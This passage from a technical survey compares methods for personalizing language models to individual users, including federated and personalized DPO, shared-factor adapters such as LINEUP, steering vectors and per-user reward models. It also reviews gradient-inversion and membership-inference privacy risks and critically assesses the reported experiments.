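Here D is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one, M limits how fast gradients change as the weights change, and ζ² is the noise from training on a few pairs at a time. Only the first term shrinks as R grows. The κ² term remains for as long as η and E stay the same. Lowering either of them reduces it, but smaller steps slow early progress and fewer local steps mean more communication for the same amount of training. (Jiang also states a worst-case lower bound proportional to Eκ²/S. If it held at every step size, it would contradict this upper bound, which goes to zero as η shrinks and R grows.)

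Removing this error would not personalize the model. When clients have equal weight, their average loss is the pooled DPO loss, so FedDPO would still produce the pooled policy, with its majority voting. In the example, −0.5 is the correct result for the server, but it suits neither client.

### pFedDPO: a shared model and a private adapter

Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, give each client a LoRA adapter that never leaves the device. In each round of their method, pFedDPO, the server sends the current shared weights to the selected clients. Each client loads them, adds the adapter it saved the last time it took part, and takes a few DPO steps that change both the shared weights and the adapter. It uploads only the change in the shared weights, and the server averages these changes as before. To answer its user, a client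 runs the latest shared weights with its own adapter.

In the one-weight example, a private adapter is an offset that each client adds to θ. Whatever θ is, client A can choose an offset that brings the sum to 1, and client B can choose one that brings it to −1. Neither client then needs to change θ, so the server receives no conflicting updates.

Real adapters can't absorb everything, and the convergence bound reflects this. It has the same form as FedDPO's, with two changes. A smaller quantity, κ_eff², is meant to replace κ². This is the diversity that would remain if every client's adapter were the best possible one for the current shared weights. The bound also gains a term Cε, where ε measures how far the actual adapters are from that optimum after only a few steps per round. The trade is favorable when

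16M²η²E(κ² − κ_eff²) > Cε

The reduction on the left shrinks with the square of the step size, while the increase on the right shrinks only if the adapters get closer to their optimum. With small steps, FedDPO has little of this error to remove, so pFedDPO can have the worse bound. Jiang and Sarkar give no formula for C, so a developer can't check the condition before training.

They also show that κ_eff² is at most κ² only approximately, and only if different clients' adapters change the weights in similar directions, which they say independently trained adapters generally don't. In their experiments the adapters cover only the attention matrices, so any disagreement in the rest of the network remains, whatever the adapter's rank. The two bounds also apply to different losses, because pFedDPO's assumes that each adapter is optimal. A lower bound for pFedDPO therefore doesn't guarantee better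 answers.

### Five clients with 120 pairs each

Jiang and Sarkar tested pFedDPO with five clients on DistilGPT-2, a small model with 82 million weights. They used two datasets, one of paired Reddit comments, with readers' votes deciding which is preferred, and one of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers.

| Method | Reddit: gradient norm | Reddit: accuracy | Chatbot: gradient norm | Chatbot: accuracy |
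|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 0.2 | 82% | 0.4–0.6 | 92% |
| pFedDPO | 0.02 | 80% | 0.2 | 95% |

The theory is about the gradient norm, which shows how close the shared weights are to settling. pFedDPO lowers it, but users would notice accuracy, which is about the same for both methods. Even the 3-point lead on chatbot answers is doubtful, because Jiang and Sarkar's separate results for the five clients, with the same method and data, average only 90% to 92%.

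All these accuracies were measured on the pairs that the clients trained on. Each client took three steps of four pairs in each of 80 rounds, so it went through its 120 pairs about eight times, and a model could score well by memorizing them. Jiang and Sarkar also divided the pairs among the clients at random, as they acknowledge in an appendix, although they call the data heterogeneous. The clients therefore differed only by chance, and the experiment can't show whether pFedDPO adapts models to different tastes.

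On the Reddit data, gradient diversity fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200 during training. That fits the theory, but diversity can also fall because training is going well, and Jiang and Sarkar did not measure it for FedDPO. As a proper test, they suggest computing gradient diversity at the same shared weights with the adapters on and off.

A practical drawback is the size of the uploads, because each client sends a change to every shared weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, a client would upload 14 gigabytes per round.

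### FedPDPO: a shared adapter and a private reward head

In *FedPDPO*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead freeze the language model and have the clients train and share a LoRA adapter. With DistilGPT-2, a client uploads about 0.3 million numbers per round, compared with 82 million in pFedDPO.

Each client keeps two parts of the model private. One is the output head, the last layer of the network, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each possible next token. The other is the bottleneck adapter, a small network that adjusts the shared features before they reach the head. The head needs 768 weights for each of about 50,000 tokens, so a client trains about 39 million weights in all, nearly half the size of the model. In each round, a client first trains its private parts with the shared adapter frozen, then trains the shared adapter with the private parts frozen.

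Zhu and colleagues add a reward model of sorts. They argue that implicit rewards generalize poorly when clients' data differ, so each client also trains a reward head, a two-layer network that reads the same internal features and gives an answer a score. The DPO loss then uses a combined gap between the chosen and rejected answers:

gap = implicit gap + w · s · explicit gap

The implicit gap is the one in ordinary DPO, and the explicit gap is the difference between the reward head's two scores. The factor s rescales the explicit gap to the same average size as the implicit one. During training, w rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so by the end the reward head has more weight than the policy in explaining the user's choices.

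The metric is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The table compares FedPDPO with the best of five other federated methods, all trained with DPO on the same small model.

| Data | How clients differ | Best rival | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 clients | How clear-cut the pairs are | 83.40% | 87.41% |
| Film reviews, 10 clients | How clear-cut the pairs are | 80.43% | 85.23% |
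| Secure code, 3 clients | Programming languages | 95.21% | 96.92% |
| Secure code, 11 clients | Programming language | 88.25% | 92.80% |
| Three separate datasets, 3 clients | Type of task | 70.61% | 73.44% |

The largest gain was 4.8 percentage points. With TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, the gain on the three separate datasets was 2.4 points. These results are more convincing than pFedDPO's because they come from unseen pairs and five runs each, but the clients are not people. Every film-review client prefers the positive review, and every code client prefers the secure program. No two clients disagree about the same answers, so the results show adaptation to different kinds of data, which a method could achieve without learning anyone's taste. Even with ten clients, each film-review client had about 900 training pairs, far more than most users would supply.

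Much of FedPDPO's gain depends on its reward head. With ten film-review clients, removing the head lowered accuracy from 85.23% to 81.94%, only 1.5 points above the best competing method. FedPDPO gives up part of DPO's idea that the policy can replace the reward model. It keeps most of DPO's savings in computation, because the reward head has only 0.2 million weights and trains together with the policy, without sampling or reinforcement learning.

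It is less clear how the reward head helps. It is not used to write answers or measure accuracy, so it must help by changing what the other parts learn. It could also do harm, since the policy changes less in response to choices that the reward head already explains.

Zhu and colleagues' reward-based baselines did worse than their DPO baselines, but the reward-based ones used one general reward model for all clients, so they are weak evidence about reward models fitted to each user. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) fit such a model in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. Their clients jointly train a selector that predicts each client's choices from a vector inferred from that client's preference pairs. The server then uses the selector to train the language model with DPO, so the devices never have to train it. With few pairs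 per client, the vectors tended to carry no information about the client, so Koo and colleagues let each client borrow from the vectors of others.

### What still leaves the device

Federated training avoids creating a central record that someone could steal or misuse, showing which responses each named user preferred. It doesn't keep those preferences secret, because the updates each client uploads depend on its training text.

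Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, show that a server can reconstruct that text while following the rules, just by inspecting what it receives. The gradient of a layer's weights is a combination of the inputs to that layer, so it reveals a space in which the representations of the private tokens must lie. Their attack searches for tokens that fit this space. On Gemma 3 4B, with sequences of 16 tokens, the reconstruction shared 98.8% of its tokens with the original for a single sequence and 92.2% for a batch of eight. Adding noise to the gradients reduced this overlap, but at the highest noise level they tested the attack against, it was still 71% for one sequence and 19% for eight. The model's accuracy on a question-answering task was largely unaffected until the noise was more than ten times stronger than that, so there is room to add more noise as a defense.

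pFedDPO uploads updates to the full weights, which is the kind of information this attack uses, and Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that such updates may reveal more than an adapter's would. Its updates would be harder to invert than those in the tests, because one upload combines three steps on four pairs each, or 24 texts. But attacks are improving on this point, and *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains over earlier methods with long sequences and large batches.

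Sharing only an adapter, as FedPDPO does, gives an attacker less information. One earlier attack works on adapters only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is 8 in FedPDPO. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this limit with a dishonest server, which alters the pretrained model and adapter it sends out so that each column of the adapter's gradient mostly copies one private token. Clients could block this attack by getting the frozen pretrained model from a source they trust. In Koo and colleagues' system, the server also collects the average of each client's preference vector, which compactly describes what the user likes.

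A private adapter can also reveal information about its training data if someone copies it from a device or a backup. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker with an adapter and its public base model can tell if a given text was in the training data. The best attacks reached an AUC of 0.775, meaning they rated a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random other text 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the four defenses tested, only dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and leaving some layers out of the adapter reduced the risk without making the model much less useful.

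Direct methods may be worse in this respect than reward-based ones. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, ran a similar test on preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. With Mistral 7B, the AUC for recognizing a whole pair was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after training with a reward model and reinforcement learning. On film reviews, an easier task, the AUCs were 0.56 and 0.51. The likely reason is that only DPO trains the policy on the recorded answers themselves. However, the reward model is also trained on them, and Feng and colleagues attacked only the policy. Their theory also predicts a higher risk with smaller datasets, such as the few dozen choices from one person used to train an adapter.

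In *SHE-LoRA* (2025), clients encrypt the parts of the adapter update that matter most, using a scheme that lets the server combine encrypted numbers without reading them. The encryption doesn't protect a stolen adapter. A user can avoid uploads altogether by training a private adapter alone, as in DITTO. Neither Jiang and Sarkar nor Zhu and colleagues compare their methods with clients that train alone, so their experiments don't show whether federation improves the answers enough to justify the exposure.

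## Small per-user settings on shared components: LINEUP and generated adapters

In FedPDPO, each client shares a small adapter and keeps about 39 million weights local. Several groups have tried the opposite, where users share nearly everything and each keeps only a few numbers.

They are usually compared with One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA. OPPU trains a private adapter for each user on her own history, such as the headlines she has written or the ratings she has given, with the ordinary supervised loss, so it needs no preference pairs.

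### How much of a private adapter is personal

In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examined OPPU adapters for Llama 2 7B. Each adapter has 4.19 million weights and is added on top of a task adapter that all users share. The users came from LaMP, a benchmark of people's past texts and labels. Its tasks include tagging films, sorting news articles, titling papers and paraphrasing tweets, with 49 to 101 users for each task.

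An adapter of this kind changes 64 of the model's weight matrices, each with an output of 4,096 numbers. For each matrix, Sui and colleagues found the 32 output directions that some users' adapters changed most. They then measured how much of the energy (the sum of squared entries) of a left-out user's change lay along those directions. The shared directions captured 54% to 68%, while 32 random directions captured 0.8%.

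Much of this overlap also appeared in a control without real users. Sui and colleagues pooled the users' examples, assigned them at random to made-up users and trained an adapter for each. Directions from these adapters captured 38% to 54% of the energy in the real users' adapters, or about two thirds to four fifths of the overlap. This shared part presumably arises because the same model is learning the same task each time. Real users' adapters add 14 to 21 percentage points.

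The remaining 32% to 46% also doesn't measure how much of an adapter is personal, because energy ignores sign. If one user's adapter pushes the output in some direction and another's pushes it the opposite way, that direction counts as fully shared. The result means that much of an adapter can be described using shared directions, but users' adapters can still differ in how they use those directions.

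The second analysis kept each user's adapter fixed and tested which of eight shared directions would lower the loss on a given query if made stronger. The rankings of these directions were slightly similar for two queries from the same user, with an average correlation of 0.15 on film tags and 0.40 on news, compared with 0.01 and 0.06 for queries from different users. But differences between queries from the same user accounted for 83% of the variation on film tags and 61% on news. A private adapter makes the same change for every query, so it can't adjust to these differences.

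Sui and colleagues used each user's history to compute a correction to the model's internal state. The correction also tended to help on that user's new queries, while corrections from other users with a similar mix of labels did not help reliably. Restricting the correction to eight dimensions learned from other users kept 35% of the benefit on film tags and 29% on news.

### A bank of factors and eight numbers

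Sui and colleagues built LINEUP around these findings. It starts with a bank of 32 factors, each a rank-4 LoRA adapter for the same 64 matrices. Training fits the whole bank on many users at once, none of them test users.

For a new user, LINEUP averages the word embeddings of her past records and compresses the result to 256 numbers. A learned map turns these into a score for each factor, s_k(u), and the highest-scoring factors become candidates. There are four candidates for tagging, sorting and rating, and 16 for writing. The current query x then adjusts the scores through a second learned map, t_k:

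z_k = s_k(u) + λ · t_k(x)

The four candidates with the highest z become active, with weights

w_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₄) )

and the model uses the weighted sum of their adapters for that query. Suppose a user's history gives her four candidates scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Without a query, the weights would be about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. If a query adds 1.5 to the second score, that factor's weight rises to 52% and the first falls to 32%. Her next query can produce a different mixture.

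The second stage corrects what the mixture misses. At one to three middle layers, LINEUP changes the internal state h to

h + V · c

where V is a shared matrix with eight columns and c is the user's code, a list of eight numbers. Another shared map guesses c from her history. Ten training steps on examples from that history then improve the guess, with a penalty for moving far from it.

LINEUP fits only those eight numbers to a new user, and they take up 16 bytes, compared with 8.4 megabytes for the private adapter. A running system also has to either store her 32 factor scores, which would add 64 bytes, or recompute them from her history.

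Fitting the code is not always worthwhile. Sui and colleagues show that if the loss is roughly quadratic, fitting beats the initial guess along a given direction only when

(q + 2ρ) · E[d²] > σ²/n

Here d is the distance from the guess to the user's ideal code, q is the curvature of the loss in that direction, ρ is the strength of the penalty, σ² is the noise in the user's examples, and n is the number of examples. With few examples the right side is large, so the guess does better unless the user's ideal code is far from it.

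### Results with long and short histories

Sui and colleagues compared LINEUP with eight baselines on six LaMP tasks. PerFit learns shifts to the model's internal state, some shared and some private. MTA merges the adapters of selected users and then trains a private one on top. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Profile-to-PEFT, which generates an adapter from a description of the user. In the table, product rating results are the typical error in stars, so lower is better. The last three columns show word overlap with the user's real text (ROUGE-1).

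| Method | Film tags | News categories | Product ratings | Headlines | Paper titles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task adapter only | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.491 | 0.186 | 0.477 | 0.520 |
| Task adapter, one past record in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.198 | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| OPPU | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.441 | 0.216 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| PerFit | 63.2% | 81.8% | 0.440 | 0.207 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
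| MTA | 52.6% | not tested | 0.468 | 0.218 | 0.537 | not tested |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 52.1% | 80.4% | 0.488 | 0.213 | 0.518 | 0.548 |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.390 | 0.222 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP leads on every task, but its 0.4-point lead on news is within the variation between training runs. The larger leads on ratings, titles and tweets were measured on only 107 to 112 test queries each. In a further test on longer texts, LINEUP beat OPPU on product reviews by 0.402 to 0.346 for the 100 users with the longest histories.

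The fitted code adds little to these scores. On film tags, accuracy was 63.4% with the first stage alone, 63.9% with the guessed code and 64.5% after fitting. The first stage alone beats OPPU without any training on the user. When Sui and colleagues removed the query's influence on the mixture, accuracy fell to 58.5%, below OPPU.

So LINEUP's advantage over a private adapter comes from adjusting to the query, and some of that advantage may have nothing to do with the user. Testing a version that chose factors by the query alone would show how much, but none of the ablations does this. The closest one picked the candidate factors at random instead of from the user's history, and accuracy dropped to 49.7%. On film tags, though, this meant the query could only be used to weight four arbitrary factors.

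Short histories are where shared components should help most, since there is little to train a private adapter on. Sui and colleagues cut the news histories, which average 220 records, to each user's earliest few:

| Method | 1 record | 8 records | 32 records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task adapter only | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Task adapter, one past record in the prompt | 75.0% | 77.0% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
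| OPPU | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| PerFit | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| LINEUP | 80.6% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 82.2% |

With one record, PerFit and the prompt did worse than ignoring the user, while LINEUP was 2.3 points ahead of the task adapter. On headlines, the task adapter alone scored 0.186. LINEUP scored 0.219 with one record and 0.222 with the full history, and OPPU scored 0.215 and 0.216. Since the full history added so little, either one headline contains almost all the useful information about a journalist, or most of the gain over the task adapter comes from something other than information about the journalist.

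### Generating an adapter in one pass

Another way to avoid training for each user is to train one hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights, to output adapters.

In Profile-to-PEFT, a language model summarizes the user's history, and the system adds two past records that resemble the current query. A frozen embedding model turns this text into one vector. The hypernetwork takes the vector, together with learned codes for a layer and a matrix within it, and outputs that matrix's two thin LoRA factors. The hypernetwork is trained on many users by attaching each user's generated adapter to the frozen language model and minimizing the supervised loss on that user's later texts. A new user then needs no training, and generating their adapter takes 0.57 seconds, compared with 19 to 23 seconds for training one.

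Tan and colleagues tested Profile-to-PEFT on ten tasks with Qwen2.5 7B. Its average ROUGE-1 on the writing tasks was 0.322, against 0.301 for OPPU, 0.310 with the full history in the prompt and 0.312 with a summary and retrieved records in the prompt. Across all ten tasks, however, Profile-to-PEFT and OPPU each did better on five. In Sui and colleagues' tests, Profile-to-PEFT did worse than OPPU on five of six tasks. The results probably differ because Sui and colleagues add their OPPU adapters to a model already trained for the task on many users' data, whereas Tan and colleagues define OPPU as training on the frozen base model.

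Tan and colleagues also tested users whose profiles were unlike those in training. Classification accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 53.2% for the base model. It was still 57.0% with a random user profile as input, so most of this gain probably comes from general skill at the tasks. The right profile mattered more for writing, where ROUGE-1 was 0.294 for the base model, 0.304 with the random profile and 0.326 with the real one. Training on a wider variety of users also improved results on unfamiliar users, but adding more users of the same kinds hardly helped.

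*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to phones, which can run a small model but usually lack the memory to train it. The hypernetwork uses the model already on the phone to turn eight of the user's past examples into a vector. Small added networks convert the vector into adapter matrices, each through a bottleneck of 16 numbers. These numbers act roughly as the weights in a blend of 16 learned matrices, much like LINEUP's weights on its factors.

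The table gives ROUGE-1 scores (0 to 100) for Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and rank-4 adapters. The percentages are the share of users who did better than with the shared adapter.

| Method | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everyone | 33.06 | 26.68 | 41.23 |
| One adapter, user's examples in the prompt | 32.57 (37%) | 23.06 (3%) | 41.03 (47%) |
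| Adapter fine-tuned for each user | 33.27 (60%) | 26.84 (60%) | 41.29 (50%) |
| Generated adapter | 34.08 (77%) | 27.70 (79%) | 41.74 (55%) |

The generated adapters scored best on all three tasks, but by only about one point on reviews and Reddit posts and half a point on titles. The fine-tuned adapters had two training steps on the eight examples, which is a weak version of per-user training, although a realistic one for a phone. Augenstein and colleagues had trained the shared adapter in the second row to use examples in the prompt, much as FSPO does but with a supervised loss. The model with that adapter predicted the users' real texts best, word by word, but the texts it generated overlapped with them least.

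When Augenstein and colleagues generated each user's adapter from another user's reviews, the score fell to 31.93, below that of the adapter everyone shares. This is the clearest evidence that the generated adapters are personal. They expect generators to fail for people unlike anyone in the training data, and think only fine-tuning would help those people much.

### A vector inside a shared adapter

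LatentPersonal, from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, needs neither a bank of factors nor generated matrices. It takes a single shared LoRA adapter, BA, and puts the user between its two matrices:

change to the weights = B · diag(z) · A

The vector z has one number for each unit of the adapter's rank. If all its entries are 1, the user gets the ordinary shared adapter. An entry of 0 switches off the corresponding channel of the adapter, and a negative entry reverses that channel's contribution.

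A small encoder infers z from a few of the user's past interactions, so adding a new user requires no training. During training, the encoder sees some of a user's interactions. The loss is the error in predicting her answers in the others, plus a penalty, β · KL, that keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal distribution. The penalty makes z less likely to encode details of particular conversations. With one past interaction as input, ROUGE-1 on HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants, fell from 0.416 to 0.268 when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty.

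On PRISM, also with one interaction, LatentPersonal scored 0.308, compared with 0.293 for putting the interaction in the prompt, 0.290 for Profile-to-PEFT and 0.284 for a LoRA adapter trained for the user. On HiCUPID, inferring z took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.05 for Profile-to-PEFT and 0.37 for training a LoRA.

On HiCUPID, ROUGE-1 was 0.416 with either one or eight interactions, although a separate personalization score rose from 5.95 to 6.24. On PRISM with eight interactions, putting examples in the prompt scored slightly higher on personalization (5.84) than LatentPersonal (5.79). Chen and colleagues also swapped vectors between users and found that each user's own vector worked better, so z carries some personal information.

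### What a DPO loss would change

OPPU, LINEUP, Profile-to-PEFT, the on-device generator and LatentPersonal all learn from what a user wrote or how she labeled things. They are direct in that they use no reward model, but they don't learn from preference pairs. Their supervised loss for a text y is −log π(y | x, c), where c is the user's code, vector or generated adapter. The DPO loss could use the same π(y | x, c) as its policy without changing the architectures, since the gradient would still flow back into the shared parts and the user's settings. P-DPO's cluster-based version already works this way, with K weights per user on K shared sets of vectors.

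DPO needs rejected examples, and a history of headlines contains none. Developers would need to collect users' choices or create the rejected examples, either from the model's own answers, as DITTO does, or from other people's texts, as C-BPO does. LatentPersonal could switch to DPO more easily because PRISM and another of its datasets already record which answers people or simulated personas preferred.

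Training with DPO would also change what the settings learn. A supervised loss makes everything in the user's text more likely, including words about its subject, such as horror if she reviews horror films. A DPO loss depends only on the differences between A and B, so when both answers discuss the same film, the subject mostly cancels and the style remains. But it also ignores anything the two answers have in common, even if she likes it.

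Developers would also have to choose a reference model, π₀. If π₀ were the base model, the implicit reward would include the general skill in the shared components. Every user's implicit reward would instead start at about zero if π₀ used the shared components with an average user's settings, and the KL penalty would then apply only to the personal part.

LINEUP's penalty on moving the code away from its first guess would also limit how far an accidental click could move it. This may be the strongest argument for combining LINEUP with a DPO loss, but it is untested. The evaluation measures would also need to change, because word overlap with a user's past text is weak evidence of which of two new answers she would choose.

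### Small settings trained on preferences

Two methods do train a small part of the model on preference pairs. The first uses steering vectors, which developers add to a model's internal state at some layer while it generates text, to push its answers toward a behavior. Developers often compute a steering vector by taking the difference between the internal states for two contrasting prompts, but Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found that such vectors may not match the intended behavior. They instead train the vector with a loss modeled on DPO, a method they call bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO).

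Each pair has an answer A that shows the behavior and an answer B that shows its opposite. At each step, training picks d as +1 or −1 at random and adds d · v to the internal state, where v is the vector. The loss is

−log σ( d · [ β log( π_dv(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π_dv(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) ] )

where π_dv is the model with the addition and π₀ is the same model without it. When d is +1, this is the DPO loss with v as the only thing to train. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector and favors B. One vector therefore learns both directions, and a user can set its sign and strength.

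In this design, the vector represents a behavior, and each user chooses only its strength. A vector fitted to one person's preference pairs would be a kind of user embedding, with 4,096 numbers at one layer of Llama 2 7B. LINEUP's correction, V · c, is already a mixture of eight steering vectors per layer, weighted separately for each user, so a BiPO-style loss could train it on users' choices.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggests that this symmetry is a weakness, and that BiPO fails at more drastic steering, as in Golden Gate Claude, an Anthropic demonstration model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every conversation. A model rarely mentions the bridge anyway, so there is little to learn from training the reversed vector to avoid it. Some personal tastes, such as a fondness for cricket metaphors, also lack a natural opposite, unlike a preference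 for short or long answers.

The second method is Latent DPO, introduced in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). It first trains the large language model, once for all users, to write answers guided by a vector z of 32 numbers, and trains an encoder to estimate which values of z go with a given answer. It then trains only a small personal encoder for each user, which reads the user's prompt and proposes values of z.

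To train the personal encoder, Zhang and colleagues turn preferences about answers into preferences about z. For a pair in which the user chose A over B, they estimate the reward of a value z as

r(z) ≈ ( q(z | A) · r(A) + q(z | B) · r(B) ) / ( q(z | A) + q(z | B) )

where q(z | A) is the shared encoder's probability of z given A. If z is four times as likely under A as under B, its estimated reward is 0.8 r(A) + 0.2 r(B). Since r(A) is the larger of the two, the estimate rises with the ratio q(z | A) / q(z | B), and the rewards themselves are not needed to rank values of z. The method samples several values, ranks them by this ratio and trains the personal encoder on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss.

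On summarization with GPT-J, learning one more preference took 0.29 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 2.62 hours for DPO with LoRA. Quality was about equal, with average win rates of 56.0% and 55.1% against the dataset's summaries. The shared stage took about 42 hours, so the total time falls below that of DPO with LoRA only after 18 preferences. The method saves computation but may not save storage, because the personal encoder starts as a copy of the shared one, which Zhang and colleagues build from the language model's embeddings and first two layers. In GPT-J, two layers hold about 400 million weights, far more than a LoRA adapter.

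These tests mostly simulate individuals with a classifier or GPT-3.5 applying one criterion, such as positive sentiment or an empathetic summary. Human judges compared 688 summaries and preferred Latent DPO's to the reference 63.3% of the time, against 54.8% for ordinary DPO, but that comparison covered the general preferences of many raters rather than one person's. Each preference also came with 50,000 to 92,500 training pairs. At the measured speed, DPO with LoRA needs about a tenth of a second per pair, so training on 100 pairs from one user would take around ten seconds, and Latent DPO would save about nine of them.

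## Comparison with per-user reward models followed by reinforcement learning

Every method so far trains the language model, or a small part attached to it, on what a user chose or wrote. A reward-based method first fits a reward model r(x, y, u), then uses it to change what the language model produces.

Fitting a per-user reward model uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss as DPO, and the reward model can be conditioned on the user in the same ways as a policy. But the reward model outputs one number for a finished answer, while a policy outputs a probability for every possible next token.

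Developers can then use the scores in three ways, of which reinforcement learning takes the most computing resources. *PILAF* (2025) points out that the usual algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), loads four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. DPO loads only the policy and the reference model.

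Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes N answers, and the system shows the user the one the reward model scores highest for her. Generating N answers per reply takes more compute, but the method limits the damage from a faulty score, because no answer can appear more than N times as often as it does under the reference model. If the reference model writes an empty summary once in a million times, best-of-16 does so at most 16 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores empty summaries.

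The third option is to steer one shared policy, either by giving it a vector for the user as an extra input or by adjusting next-token probabilities during generation to favor continuations with a high expected reward.

*GIFT* (2025) notes that a reward model can score answers nobody has judged, while DPO learns only from recorded comparisons. Developers can also keep the reward model when they replace the language model. However, reinforcement learning can exploit the reward model's mistakes. DPO has no reward model to exploit, but it can also over-optimize, as P-DPO's empty summaries show.

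### Three systems that share policies among users

Training a separate policy for every user by reinforcement learning would be very expensive, and the best-known systems avoid it in different ways. Personalized Soups, the 2023 method whose data Li and colleagues used for their six profiles, trains one reward model and one policy for each preference on a fixed list. The list has three pairs of opposites, so there are six policies. A user takes one side of each pair, and the system averages the weights of the three matching policies:

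θ(u) = w₁·θ₁ + w₂·θ₂ + w₃·θ₃

Six training runs therefore cover eight kinds of user, and with ten pairs of opposites, 20 runs would cover 1,024. Averaging weights isn't the same as averaging behavior, but it often works for networks that started from the same checkpoint. The bigger limitation is that someone has to split people's preferences into named components beforehand, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

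Their own method, variational preference learning (VPL), needs no list. An encoder reads a few of the user's labeled pairs and outputs a probability distribution over a vector z, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Training combines the Bradley-Terry loss with the same kind of KL penalty on z as in LatentPersonal. Reinforcement learning then trains a single policy, π(y | x, z), on randomly drawn values of z, with rewards computed from the same z. For a new user, the encoder infers z from her pairs, and the policy needs no further training.

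Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which makes it hard to train one policy on all of them. One likely cause is that the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite best gap for a user who never contradicts herself, so the size of her rewards depends on when training stops. They replace each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the answer to a randomly drawn alternative:

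r̃(A, z) = average over B of σ( r(A, z) − r(B, z) )

The reward is between 0 and 1 for every user, which would also have limited P-DPO's empty summaries. With rewards in that range and β = 0.5, the best policy can raise the odds of one answer against another by a factor of at most exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, so an answer that appears once in a million times stays rare. With β = 0.05, the limit is exp(20), nearly 500 million, which gives little protection.

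"Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning" (VPL) trains policies only for simulated mazes and robots. With language models, it measures only how well the reward model ranks pairs of responses. One test had two simulated users, one of whom valued helpfulness and the other honesty, and excluded pairs on which the users agreed. VPL ranked 76% of pairs correctly with Llama 2 7B, compared with 47% for a pooled reward model. With four such users and the smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61% and 53%. These results show that z, the vector VPL infers for each user, can represent a user's preferences, but not that a language model trained on the rewards would write to suit them.

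Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present a simpler structure called PReF. It treats a user's reward as a weighted sum of J scores that all users share:

r(x, y, u) = λ₁(u)·φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_J(u)·φ_J(x, y)

One network computes the scores φ for all users, and each user has their own weights λ. Suppose φ₁ measures detail and φ₂ measures formality. Answer A scores 2 and 0, and answer B scores 0 and 1. For a user with weights 0.5 and −0.5, A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of −0.5. With this gap of 1.5, she chooses A 82% of the time. A user with the opposite weights chooses A 18% of the time.

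Training learns both the scores and their weights from pairs that many users have judged, so nobody has to name the scores in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues later had GPT-4 describe the learned scores, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". For a new user, the system keeps the scores fixed and fits the weights by ordinary logistic regression. This simple structure also lets it calculate which question would be most informative about the user's weights and ask that one next, which FSPO doesn't learn to do.

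In the human test, 28 volunteers each judged 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 judgments set their weights. In the other 15, they compared GPT-4o's default answer with a version personalized using those weights, and preferred the personalized one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The figure in the paper's abstract of only ten responses needed from a user comes from simulations with a language model as the judge. In those simulations, PReF scored 83% after ten responses and VPL 80%. After five responses, VPL was slightly ahead, 78% to 77%.

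The scores came from simulated users and a reward model with 0.5 billion weights, yet they transferred to real people and to GPT-4o, whose weights Shenfeld and colleagues did not train. This is a practical advantage over P-DPO or a private adapter, which work only with the model they were trained on. But the volunteers did not compare PReF with a pooled reward model, fitted to everyone, which might also have beaten GPT-4o's default answers. In the simulations, PReF's win rate was higher than a pooled reward model's by about 10 points on users derived from PRISM and by more than 25 points on users with two assigned traits each.

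Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently use the same weighted sum. They prove that if all users have the same preferences, a reward model that adapts to each user can't reach a lower error than one that doesn't, and will generally need more data. The benefit of adapting should therefore depend on how much users disagree.

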